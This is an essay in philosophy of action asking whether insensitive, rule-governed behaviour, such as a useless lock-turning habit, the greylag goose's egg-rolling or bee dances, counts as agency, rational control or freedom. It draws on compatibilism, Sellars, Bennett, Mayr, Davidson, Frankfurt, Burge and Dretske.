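# Whether Rigid, Rule-Governed Behaviour Counts as Agency: Compatibilist Tests of Freedom and Rational Control

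## The question and the terms it needs

Two people have locked their front doors every night for years. Then each learns that the lock has broken and turning the key does nothing. The first stops turning it and wedges a chair under the handle. The second also believes the lock is broken, but keeps turning the key every night. Nobody could have told the two apart by watching them until the reason for turning the key was gone.

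The second person's behaviour is *insensitive*, meaning that it stays the same when something that should change it has changed. The term is of little use unless we specify what the behaviour is insensitive to. Her locking doesn't depend on the state of the lock, but she might well leave the key alone if the house were on fire. Philosophers of action and free will have argued over many such cases, including compulsions, addictions, habits, and the digger wasp, which is reputed to repeat one routine for as long as an experimenter keeps undoing its result. These cases, and similar ones involving machines, raise the question of whether anyone or anything is *doing* something, and if so, whether the behaviour is rational or free.

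### Determinism and how behaviour comes about

Decisions may well have causes. If they do, we can't distinguish the two people by saying that something causes the second to lock her door, whereas the first decides for himself.

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* states it with two propositions. Let P be a complete description of the universe at some past moment, say 100 million years ago, and L the conjunction of all the laws of nature. Determinism is true if P and L together entail a single future. This does not imply that anyone can predict that future, since no human knows P or could work out the consequences. Determinism also differs from fatalism because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out, laws could govern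 everything without any god or destiny having intended the result.

In a deterministic world, earlier causes determine the chair under the first person's door handle as fully as the second person's nightly turn of the key. *Incompatibilists* conclude that neither person acts freely in such a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments for this. The first is that a person acts of her own free will only if she could have done otherwise, and nobody can do otherwise if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The second is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of what she does, but in a deterministic world conditions sufficient for her action were in place before her birth.

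The philosopher Carl Ginet strengthened the argument from alternatives in 1966 with what became known as the Consequence Argument. It says that nobody has power over the past or the laws of nature, or over the fact that these entail the future, so nobody has power over the future. The argument assumes that powerlessness over a fact extends to its consequences, as it seems to in poker. A player with two pairs who can change neither his opponent's straight flush nor the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs cannot change the fact that he has lost.

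*Compatibilism* is the view that people could be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists reply directly to the Consequence Argument. They grant that nobody can alter the past, but hold that a person may have an ability such that, if she had used it, the past would have been different. They think freedom requires only this weaker ability. Other compatibilists deny that responsibility requires alternatives. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act he could not have avoided. In a close variant of his example, Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black, who wants Smith dead, is ready to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems as guilty as any other murderer. Philosophers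 still dispute whether the example works. If it does, Jones's guilt depends on the process that led to the shooting, in which Black played no part.

Compatibilists of quite different kinds distinguish free from unfree behaviour by how its causes worked. They cannot do so by asking whether it had a cause, because they allow that all behaviour may have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the Stoic Chrysippus already held that all choices are determined and that responsibility depends on how they are determined. Ayer (1954), in *Freedom and Necessity*, gave the modern version, in which the opposite of freedom is constraint and an action is unfree only when it has "a special sort of cause". In his example, he would not be acting freely if a neurosis made him cross the room whether he wanted to or not, but he acts freely if he crosses it without such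 a neurosis, even though his walk still has causes.

Ayer also argued that removing the causes would not help. If a choice has no cause and is an accident, then it is a matter of chance that the person chose as he did, and it would be irrational to hold him responsible for it. The same reasoning applies to the example of the doors. If the second person's brain contained a random element, so that she happened to leave the key alone one night in ten, she would be less predictable but no better at responding to the broken lock. Incompatibilists who believe in free will can use this point too, because even if both people's choices were undetermined, one would still want to know what the first person has that the second lacks.

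In the seventeenth century, the compatibilist Thomas Hobbes took freedom to be doing what one wants without obstacles. By that standard the second person is free, because she wants to turn the key and nothing stops her. That standard is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection with a more extreme case, in which a person having psychotic hallucinations does exactly what she wants, unhindered, but hardly acts of her own free will. An adequate account has to consider how wants arise and whether they respond to anything. Many recent compatibilists say that they should respond to reasons, an approach called reasons-responsiveness.

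### Reasons for action

A *reason for action* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adopts this definition from T. M. Scanlon for what philosophers call normative reasons. Such a reason need not be decisive. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone present is a reason to keep quiet, and may outweigh the first. On the usual view, normative reasons are facts. For example, the fact that a lock is broken is a reason not to bother with the key.

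A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which someone acts. Often it is also a reason that favours the act. In Alvarez's (2008) example, her need for iron is a reason for her to eat more spinach, and if she eats it because she needs iron, that need is also her motivating reason. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so the consideration he acts on is false and favours nothing. The fact that he *believes* her unfaithful is what explains the killing. Someone who asks why a piece of behaviour occurred may therefore want to know what favoured it, what the agent's reason for it was, or what caused it. Only the last question has an answer for every piece of behaviour that has a cause, including a heartbeat.

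A reason can also exist without anyone recognising it. In an example of Judith Thomson's, flipping the light switch when you get home will, by an unforeseeable coincidence, cause a lightning flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. That fact is a strong reason not to flip the switch, but you don't know about it, so flipping the switch is reasonable. Some philosophers conclude that only facts a person is in a position to know bear on what she ought to do. Others say that you ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but may flip it given the facts you know. Many on both sides agree that judgements about whether a person is rational or culpable depend on what she knew or believed, which matters more here than their disagreement.

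Much of the evidence about rigid behaviour depends on this distinction. There was a reason to stop locking the door as soon as the bolt broke. If the second person hadn't known about it, she would have gone on turning the key, and an observer who did know might have taken her for an automaton, though she would have been acting as sensibly as anyone could with her information. Her persistence looks rigid only because she does know. So before calling a creature insensitive to a reason, we should ask whether it had the relevant information. We can usually find out by asking a person, but it is much harder to say what would count as an insect having that information.

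### Three questions about one piece of behaviour

*Is it an agent's doing at all?* Agency is the capacity to do things, such as pick up a cup of coffee, as opposed to having things happen in or to one, such as a heartbeat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, explains action in terms of intentional action. If you turn on the light on purpose and alert a burglar without meaning to, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which you did intentionally. On less demanding conceptions, simple organisms act without having beliefs, intentions or any other mental representations.

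Rational control means controlling one's behaviour by recognising and weighing reasons. A person can lack it on some occasion and still act. Calling her behaviour irrational even seems to require that she acted. It makes sense to call someone foolish for turning a useless key every night, but not for having a heartbeat, because only turning the key is something she does. So evidence that behaviour is irrational is poor evidence that no agent performed it.

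*Is it free enough for praise or blame?* The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a falling branch that breaks a car window is causally responsible for the damage but not morally responsible, because branches are not moral agents. As a neutral starting point, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines free will as the kind of control over conduct that moral responsibility requires. John Martin Fischer, however, thinks that determinism would rule out free will but not moral responsibility, because responsibility requires a weaker kind of control. The wording "free enough for praise or blame" is meant to avoid taking a side in this disagreement.

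The answers can vary independently. A driver who hands over her car at gunpoint acts for an excellent reason, but she does not act freely. Animals seem able to choose what to do, yet most people would not say they have free will. The second door-locker seems to act, and to act irrationally. Whether she is free is unclear, and would depend on whether she could stop if she saw enough reason to.

Writers on the subject slide from one question to another. Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), wrote that people regard systems capable of action as "loci of responsibility". He explained the phrase as meaning centres from which behaviour is directed, which concerns doing, but the word "responsibility" makes readers think of blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces one family of theories by claiming that *agency* involves a sensitivity to certain reasons, and in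 the next sentence says that an agent who lacks this sensitivity does not act with *free will*. The second claim may be true, but it doesn't follow from the first, because a creature might be an agent and have no free will.

### The argument from insensitivity

The slide does most harm in an argument that many people find natural when they first hear about the wasp or the compulsive:

1. Agency requires sensitivity to reasons.
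2. Some rule-governed behaviour has no such sensitivity.
3. So that behaviour is not agency.

The argument is valid if "agency" and "sensitivity to reasons" keep the same meaning throughout. However, Premise 1 means something different for each of the three questions, and it is more plausible for some than for others.

If "agency" means rational control, premise 1 is close to a definition, since control through the recognition of reasons needs some sensitivity to them. The conclusion is then only that the behaviour is not under rational control, which the second door-locker's family could have said without the argument.

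If "agency" means the freedom that praise and blame require, premise 1 becomes a substantive theory of responsibility, with serious defenders. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, describe the relevant control, roughly, as action that comes from the agent's own "weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". On this reading, premise 1 would imply that nobody deserves blame for the insensitive behaviour, though somebody may still have done it.

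If "agency" means doing something at all, the conclusion is that nobody is locking the door, which is startling, and premise 1 is at its most doubtful. The standard conception gives the premise some support by tying intentional action closely to acting for a reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing to be said for turning them on, and it does seem wrong to say that he acts for a reason. But acting for a reason tonight is not the same as being disposed to act differently if the reason lapsed. A woman might lock her door to keep burglars out and still be unable to absorb the news about the bolt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists levels of action, and it puts goal-directed activity such as a spider's below intentional action. If a spider's movements can be its own doing, then either doing something requires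 no sensitivity to reasons, or "reasons" must include something much simpler than considerations that a creature weighs.

I suspect most readers would agree that the argument is persuasive when they take the premise on a reading that makes it nearly a definition, and the conclusion on a different reading that makes it startling.

 The equivocation is easy to miss because the same three sentences serve for both.

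Premise 2 also needs care, because the sensitivity it denies must be the same sensitivity that premise 1 requires, and a single failure seldom shows that this is missing. Someone who ignores a broken bolt is insensitive to the bolt but might still respond to a fire, a bribe or a doctor's advice, and a theory of agency or freedom might require only some of these responses. The phrase "rule-governed" also covers very different things: a planet whose orbit fits an equation, a clerk who consults a manual, and an animal running what the biologist Ernst Mayr called a closed program, one that experience cannot appreciably alter. Unlike the planet, the clerk understands his rule and could put the manual down.

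## Fitting a rule, following a rule and running a closed program

The orbit of Mars fits laws that nothing in Mars contains, whereas a clerk who refuses a refund because his manual requires a receipt has read the rule and applied it to the customer. Immanuel Kant based his account of the will on this contrast in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, the 1785 book now better known as the *Groundwork*. He wrote that everything in nature works by laws, but only rational beings can act "according to the conception of laws". Getting from a law to an action takes reasoning (refunds need receipts, this customer has none, so no refund), and Kant concluded that the will is simply practical reason.

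A blink does not clearly fit either side of Kant's contrast. Someone who blinks when a fly heads for her eye has not consulted a rule about protecting eyes, but her body contains wiring that closes the lid in these circumstances. Mars has no comparable mechanism for following its orbit. So behaviour can merely fit a rule, as an orbit does. It can come from a rule that evolution, training or an engineer has built in, as a blink does. Or it can come from an agent who grasps the rule and acts on it, as the clerk does.

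### Sellars on patterns that nobody has in mind

Wilfrid Sellars, in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), argued in effect that nobody could come to grasp rules without first behaving in ways that others had instilled. He began with the natural thought that learning to speak means learning to obey the rules of a language. Obeying a rule, as opposed to happening to conform to it, seems to require understanding it. But rules are stated in words, so a child would first need another language in which to understand them, then another for the rules of that language, and so on without end, and could never begin to learn.

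The child's "mice" matches the English pattern by no coincidence, so saying that the child merely conforms to the rule leaves something out. Sellars's solution was what he called pattern-governed behaviour. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* reproduces Sellars's 1974 definition, on which such behaviour shows a pattern because of reinforcement rather than an intention to produce it. Reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce the pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. The parents who correct "mouses" grasp the rule, and their corrections shape the child's speech long before the child could state the rule.

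Sellars's 1954 paper also applied the idea to honeybees. Each turn in a returning bee's dance occurs because of the dance as a whole, but the bee does not need to have the dance in mind. Dancing in this way helped groups of bees to survive, so natural selection shaped the bees' behaviour as parents shape a child's.

Pattern-governed behaviour can go wrong in a way that an orbit can't. If astronomers found Mars off its predicted path, they would correct their theory or look for another body nearby, not conclude that Mars had made a mistake. But a clock that strikes thirteen has malfunctioned. Sellars accounted for this by separating rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike the right hour. It has no duties itself, though its owner may have a duty to mend it. So even when a piece of behaviour is incorrect, whatever produced it may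 not have understood the standard.

### Bennett's honeybees

In *Rationality* (1964), Jonathan Bennett asked what a bee would have to do before we could say that it understood. Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, recalled that the book began when he could not say why an amoeba's oozing away from a drop of acid does not show that the amoeba thinks there is acid behind it. He started from behaviour that is plainly not rational and added to it one step at a time, rather than starting from human talk and asking what would have to be removed before it stopped being rational.

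Bennett started from the waggle dance, which Karl von Frisch had shown lets a scout bee direct other bees to food she has visited. Dennett, in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, a chapter that retraces the argument of the book, quotes Bennett's verdict on real bees: "Apian dances are regular; human talk is rule-guided." The dances fit rules that the bees themselves do not have. To have a rule, Bennett held, a creature must be able to break it. There must also be what he called denial behaviour, a distinctive act that a bee performs when, and only when, it has just seen a dance or a foraging flight that it *knows* to breach the rules. Suppose that a scout dances for a clover field to the north, and another bee that has just found the field bare buzzes at her. That looks more like a rule that bees have, though the buzz might be another reflex.

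Bennett therefore gave his imaginary bees more abilities. They acquire dances about the past and the future as well as the present, and about danger as well as food. The elements combine, so bees that can dance "there was food here" and "there will be danger there" can also dance "there was danger here". Other bees must be able to dispute a denial, because otherwise one bee could wreck the system by denying everything. Disputes involve reasons, and some bees must be able to recognise a bad one, which means seeing that an inference of that form is never sound. The bees now respond to what is past or universal, and not only to what is present and particular. Bennett took this to be what separates humans from other animals, and he argued that it requires a language. He retracted that argument in 1976, but by 1986 he thought he had been too hasty.

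### How well the conditions hold up

Something can break a rule without having it, as a worn clock does, and Bennett didn't claim otherwise. It is less clear whether having a rule requires the ability to break it. Kant described a being whose reason infallibly determines its will, so that it always does what it recognises as required. It would act on its idea of the law and never break it. Kant and Bennett can both be right if "able to break" means that the being would act differently if it understood the law differently. An accountant who has made no error in thirty years still has the rules of bookkeeping, partly because she would make different entries if she came to think that the rules required them. A cash register couldn't do this, because it has no understanding of the rules to change.

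Breaches are also hard to tell from exceptions. According to *How Animals Communicate*, returning foragers often do not dance when food is plentiful. They may have broken the rule "dance when you have found food", or kept a longer rule, "dance when you have found food and the hive is short of it". Any sequence of movements fits some sufficiently complicated rule, so watching the dancer alone won't show which of these is right. Denial behaviour would help, because other bees would object to some omissions and let others pass. Pettit makes a similar point about people in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*. Conditioning can make even a simple animal sensitive to instances of a class, but people, who teach and learn from one another, can also recognise that if they classify something differently, at least one of them is going wrong.

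Denial behaviour has its own weakness, because a spelling checker can show it without knowing any rules of spelling. The checker underlines a word if and only if the word is missing from its list. Bennett's condition excludes it only by using the word "knows", which is much of what we wanted explained. In the later steps, he tries to justify that word by making denial part of a practice of giving and criticising reasons. Bees that did everything he imagines would surely have rules, but many creatures that do far less still seem to deserve a better description than "regular".

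Dennett objects that Bennett leaves no room for the cases in between. He thinks trees, fungi and bees do things *for* reasons without *having* reasons. Some gazelles, for example, leap high while a predator chases them. The leap advertises their fitness, and predators tend to ignore the leapers. Natural selection has kept the behaviour for that reason, which neither gazelle nor lion need understand. Dennett adds that young children perform thousands of speech acts before they clearly have reasons for what they say, and that Bennett's strict view would imply that none of this is communication. The point about children is strong, but the gazelle example is weaker, because Dennett's sense of acting for a reason is much less demanding than the one we use when we ask what someone's reason was for locking a door. The benefit of the leap need not correspond to anything the gazelle perceives or wants.

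Hurley challenges the demand for generality more directly in *Making Sense of Animals*. An animal might act for its own reasons, from its own perspective, in one kind of situation and be unable to carry the reasoning over to another. Hurley describes such a creature as having "islands of practical rationality". Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, keeps the demand for concepts. He holds that a creature with concepts must be able to recombine them freely, as Bennett's imaginary bees recombine the elements of their dances, and he finds no convincing reason to think that real honeybees can. Both may be right if acting for a reason requires less than having concepts. In that case, Bennett's conditions work best as a test of whether a creature grasps a rule *as* a rule, and a bee that fails the test may still be acting, and perhaps acting for a reason.

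### Closed programs and the greylag goose

Ernst Mayr provided a useful vocabulary for built-in rules. He distinguished processes that only follow natural laws, such as the cooling of hot iron, from processes that a program directs. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) defines a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program exists in some material form before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to influence the process. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone released from the hand falls predictably, and is therefore as programmed as anything else. Mayr replied that, by this reasoning, a stone that fell in the mountains and killed someone was programmed to kill. He counted some reflexes, including the blink, as programmed, but suspected that the knee-jerk is only an irrelevant by-product of how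 certain nerves work.

Mayr conceded that biologists infer a program from the behaviour itself. If the only evidence for a program is that a bird always does the same thing, saying that it does so because of its program explains nothing further.

Mayr had used the term "closed program" by 1964, and he contrasted closed programs with open ones at length in *Behavior programs and evolutionary strategies* (1974). In a closed program the genes supply complete instructions, while an open program leaves something for experience to fill in. A gosling, for example, inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns early in life which object to treat as the parent. Mayr thought that closed programs control most instinctive behaviour in insects and open ones most behaviour in higher animals, but he allowed that solitary wasps, the group that includes the digger wasp, learn where their nests are.

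The behaviour a closed program produces can still respond to present circumstances, because "closed" describes only what can change the program over a lifetime. An insect that inherited the instruction "turn aside from whatever you touch" might find its way round every stone in a garden without learning anything.

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen studied what has become the standard example of a built-in program that runs to completion. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she looks away and back again, makes several short head movements towards the egg, and then stretches out her neck, as Intropsych's *Konrad Lorenz* describes. She hooks the underside of her bill over the egg and draws it back towards the nest, swinging her bill from side to side. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she carries on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it.

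Even in the classic case of the egg-rolling goose, only part of the behaviour is insensitive to the loss of the egg. The goose continues the pull towards the nest but stops the side-to-side swings that keep the egg from rolling off course. These swings are an example of the taxis in the title of Lorenz and Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), a movement that a stimulus steers from moment to moment. University of Basel's *Hardwired Programs* therefore slightly overstates the rigidity when it describes the behaviour as unchanged after the egg has gone or an artificial object has taken its place.

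The experiment shows that the goose's pull can continue without the egg, but more than one kind of mechanism could produce that result. The goose could be running a fixed sequence of muscle commands, or it could be a feedback system, which adjusts its output to keep some perceived quantity where it should be. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, models the goose in the second way, and the simulated system also keeps moving when that quantity suddenly disappears.

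### Innate, rigid and unthinking

Instinctive, mechanical and mindless mean different things, though people tend to apply all three to the goose's behaviour as if they were the same. Under William James's 1887 definition, an instinct produces certain ends without foresight of them, which makes it unthinking, and without previous education in the performance, which makes it innate. These two properties are separate, and the definition does not require an instinct to be rigid.

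Some innate behaviour is not rigid. Verplanck (1955), in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, describes how a male stickleback courts a female carrying eggs. He zigzags towards her and then swims to the entrance of his nest. If she doesn't follow, he turns back and repeats this until she does. He may have no more foresight than the goose, but he repeats the routine only when it has failed. Rigid behaviour can also be learned, as with the woman who turns her useless key every night, or a man who keeps typing his old PIN for weeks after the bank has changed it.

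Thought does not guarantee flexibility. A clerk can read an outdated manual carefully and still make the same mistake each time. A cyclist talking to a friend, however, keeps correcting her balance without thinking about it, a skill that is learned and flexible.

Bennett thought that whether an animal's behaviour calls for explanation in terms of thoughts does not depend on whether the behaviour is innate or learned. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards. In a 1983 commentary that Dennett quotes, Bennett wrote that if a fairly narrow range of physical stimuli sets off the call, we should explain the call by those stimuli and stop describing the monkey as responding to a threat from a leopard. This would hold whether the monkey had inherited the connection or learned it. The richer description would have support if the call were set off by a variety of sights and sounds with nothing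 in common except that they all indicate a leopard.

### Four things that behaviour can be insensitive to

Some behaviour does not adjust to obstacles. A wind-up toy that reaches a wall keeps marching against it, whereas a person crossing the hall steps round a chair. In a founding paper of cybernetics from 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow wrote that in a voluntary action we select "a specific purpose, not a specific movement". If they were right, we should expect the movement to change when something blocks it and the purpose to stay the same. Vitale's *The Teleological Program* (2021) quotes the remark and traces part of Mayr's thinking to the 1943 paper.

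A lawn sprinkler on a timer is insensitive to whether the result has been reached, so it keeps watering through a downpour. Someone absorbed in a telephone call may likewise keep scrubbing a saucepan that is already clean. Writers on the digger wasp describe a similar fault, saying that it inspects a burrow again when it has only just done so. The goose is a related case. Her egg has not arrived, but she keeps moving her bill even though nothing she does with it can now bring the egg back.

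A man who still buys cat food on special offer a month after his cat has died is insensitive to whether the result is worth having. He may be quite alert otherwise, looking for the tins in another aisle if the shop has moved them and stopping when he has his usual six. He succeeds in buying the food every time, even though it has no value to him.

Finally, suppose someone mows his lawn at six on a Sunday morning while the baby next door is asleep. He steers round the flower beds, he will stop when the grass is short, and he does want it short. The sleeping baby is a reason *against* pursuing that result, but this reason doesn't affect him. This case differs from the cat food case because nothing has made a short lawn less desirable in itself.

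Success in one of these respects tells us little about the others. A car's navigation system will find a way round every closed road to a party the hosts have cancelled. A toddler may strain to reach a ball through a fence when there is an open gate beside her, yet lose interest in the ball as soon as her father says it's lunchtime. Lack of information can also produce any of the four, as when the mower has no information about the baby.

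An engineer could give the toy a bumper that turns it round, the sprinkler a moisture sensor and the mower a device that detects sleeping babies. But reasons against mowing might also include a hedgehog in the grass, a funeral passing in the street or a promise to leave the lawn to a nephew who wants the money, and no list of them would be complete. Sensitivity to reasons against a course of action is therefore the hardest of the four to build in. It is also the hardest to test for. Removing the goose's egg shows that she will finish the pull without it, but testing whether she would abandon a good egg because a fox had appeared would require exposing her to a fox.

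## How little flexibility an agent can have

William James thought that how a thing responds to an obstacle shows whether it is pursuing an end. In a passage of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces, he compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. Both take the straightest line they can. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it for ever and never pass round its edge, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it swims under the rim and out. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only by luck, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

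An agent can be rigid about ends. Romeo goes on wanting Juliet whatever anyone tells him about her family, and nobody takes this as a sign that he isn't acting. A man who keeps buying food for his dead cat may be foolish or grieving, but he is certainly acting too. Rigidity about means does count against agency, because when a movement carries on regardless of what is in its way, we lose much of our reason for thinking that it was aimed at a goal.

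Rigid behaviour is only evidence against agency, not proof of its absence. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) begins with a honeybee bouncing against a window pane, and notes that we tend to ascribe less agency to a creature whose behaviour is obviously automatic or repetitive. The bee does look like an iron filing pulled against a card by a magnet. But the same bee can fly round a hedge, and she may be unable to detect the glass as an obstacle. A man who jabs at the button of a broken lift for five minutes is behaving just as rigidly, but jabbing the button is still something he does.

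Being able to reach a goal by flexible means doesn't settle whether something is an agent either. A car's cruise control, which *The Things We Do* uses to discuss purpose, opens the throttle on a hill and so keeps the speed steady. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes how the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by plasticity (reaching the goal by different routes and from different starting points) and persistence (compensating for disturbances along the way). A marble will roll to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim, so Nagel added a further condition to exclude it, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Romeo is arguably more flexible than the cruise control, since he can give up climbing and send a message through the nurse, while it only ever does more or less of one thing. But that is a difference of degree, and philosophers who want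 a sharper boundary have looked for something else that an agent must have.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

On the standard causal theory, Romeo differs from the filings because he moves as a result of wanting Juliet and believing that she is behind the wall. Davidson (2001) gives the example of a cook who adds sage to a stew. She wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. This desire and belief make sense of what she does, but she could have both and still drop the sage in only because somebody jogged her elbow. She would then have a reason for adding sage without acting on it. Davidson thought the difference lies in whether the desire and belief cause her to add the sage.

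The theory also covers things people do without meaning to, such as alerting a burglar by turning on the light. Even a miscalculation is an action because the person was intentionally doing a sum, although nobody can set out to miscalculate.

The best-known counterexample to the causal theory of action is Davidson's own. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. They evidently have to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks the example troubles us because the climber has lost control, and concludes that a theory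 of action should start from control. He admits that this doesn't refute the causal theory by itself, since its defenders can try to explain control in causal terms.

Davidson's conditions concern what actually caused a movement, not whether the agent could have adjusted it, so a single action might be completely rigid. Any demand for flexibility comes from his account of belief. He held that we can ascribe beliefs and desires only to a creature whose behaviour makes sense by rational standards. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), he also held that creatures without language lack the mental states that produce actions. It would follow that a dog fetching a stick and a one-year-old reaching for a spoon are not acting in the full sense. Many people will find this harder to accept than anything about the climber. But it follows from Davidson's view of belief, and someone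 who thinks that dogs have beliefs can keep the causal theory and count dogs as agents.

### Guidance by the creature itself

Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that the causal theory is wrong to focus on what came before a movement. He thought we should ask whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens. In an example that Di Nucci quotes, a driver who is satisfied with his car's speed and direction lets it coast downhill without ever touching the controls. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

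Frankfurt thus included James's flexible means in the definition of action, but he required only that the agent be ready to adjust. A movement that meets no obstacle can be an action if the agent would have adjusted it had it met one. He saw that a readiness to adjust isn't sufficient, because the agent must also guide the movement herself. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, and the mechanism responsible will correct for changes, but the person does not widen them.

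Frankfurt thought the contrast between actions and mere happenings applied to spiders as well as humans. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and makes them move in the same pattern, the spider is no longer walking. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* sets out his reasoning in steps. Spiders do not have intentions, so intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same in humans, intentions cannot explain it in humans either.

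One may doubt the premise that spiders lack intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the question and cites work on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which Jackson has studied, will take a long detour to reach prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. One may also doubt that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that people act purposively in two ways, sometimes without awareness of reasons and sometimes because they are aware of them, and that each needs its own kind of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a related distinction, between what animals can do and what humans do intentionally, back at least to Plato and Aristotle. If Butterfill is right, spiders show that one kind of action needs no intentions, but the causal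 theory might still be true of the other.

Frankfurt's account is weakest on the widening pupils, because it depends on whether the creature or only some mechanism inside it guides the movement, and he didn't explain that distinction. We also can't ask a spider whether it is moving its legs, the way we can ask a woman whether she is moving her arm.

Tyler Burge tried to supply the missing distinction in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009). He started from things animals plainly do, such as eating, swimming and mating, and thought that philosophers make agency too intellectual when they require beliefs and intentions. On his rough characterisation, which Pollon quotes from a later book, action is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" and comes from its central behavioural capacities. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, acts when it turns its body to bring its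 gullet to food. The widening of its gullet is not an action, because it involves only part of the organism. Shivering and coughing are useful behaviours of the whole animal, but Burge classed them as passive because peripheral systems normally produce them.

Burge's threshold for agency is the lowest so far, and it depends little on flexibility. He allowed that agency at the simplest levels may be just reaction. He excluded reflexes because they bypass the animal's central capacities, and would have excluded them even if they were flexible.

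Pollon objects that a single cell has no suitable centre. The nucleus is the obvious candidate, but by switching genes on and off it regulates nearly everything in the cell, including the processes Burge wanted to exclude. Burge could answer that supplying a cell with proteins isn't the same as steering it, but he would then have to say what does steer it. Pollon also complains that a theory which lists examples and leaves science to find what unites them is trivial, because no finding could refute it. That seems harsh, since people could identify gold long before chemists could say what it was.

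The human reflex is a more awkward case for Burge. He wrote that in relatively complex animals the classical reflex arc does not even pass through the central nervous system. But the stretch reflex, such as the knee-jerk, runs through the spinal cord, which is part of that system. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes evidence that the brain's motor cortex also varies the strength of this reflex. Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues have trained mice, rats, monkeys and humans to make their reflexes larger or smaller. So even the standard example of a peripheral process is partly under central influence, and Burge's boundary would have to be a matter of degree.

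### What learning and wanting might add

In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), Fred Dretske required more than coordination. He also required that what a creature's internal state *indicates* explain what the creature does. A thermostat fails this test. A metal strip inside it bends as the room cools, and the bending both indicates the temperature and switches on the heating. But the bending switches on the heating because an engineer who knew what it indicated connected the strip to the furnace. What the bending indicates therefore explains what the engineer did, not what the thermostat does. A plant that flowers when the days lengthen fails for a similar reason. It has its mechanism because natural selection favoured a similar one in its ancestors.

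Learning can change what explains an animal's behaviour. Suppose a young bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. From then on, it turns away when it sees a monarch. A state of its brain indicates that a monarch is present, and through the bird's experience that state has come to control its movements *because* it indicates this. Dretske concluded that what this state means now helps to explain what the bird does. The bird will also avoid the viceroy, a butterfly that resembles the monarch, and it then acts on a false representation, much as a person might.

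Dretske's requirement concerns past flexibility. Once the bird has learned to avoid monarchs, it might never be able to learn otherwise, and the avoidance would still be its own doing. The requirement excludes any creature running one of Mayr's closed programs, however nimbly it gets round obstacles, and this is hard to believe of some newborn animals. An hour-old foal struggles up, falls and tries again, and it would be strange to say that it does nothing until it has learned from falling. The trained reflexes raise the opposite worry, that the requirement includes too much, because learning has altered how a signal of muscle stretch controls the muscle, but a trained knee-jerk is still only a reflex. Dretske could reply that the trainers rewarded the size of the response, so what the signal indicates does not explain why its control of the muscle changed.

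In "On Being Simple Minded" (2004), Peter Carruthers focuses more on how an animal's internal states fit together than on where they come from. He argues that a creature has a mind if it has distinct beliefs and desires that combine to select its behaviour. A honeybee that has found a patch of clover can use what she knows about its location either to fly there again or to direct other bees by her dance. Because the same information can serve both purposes, it cannot simply be a step in a chain from stimulus to movement. Carruthers concludes that ants and bees have minds. He in effect keeps the causal theory but requires much less for belief than Davidson did. Hurley similarly requires that when an animal acts intentionally, perception alone does not determine its response, and that the animal can make mistakes and try other means to the same end.

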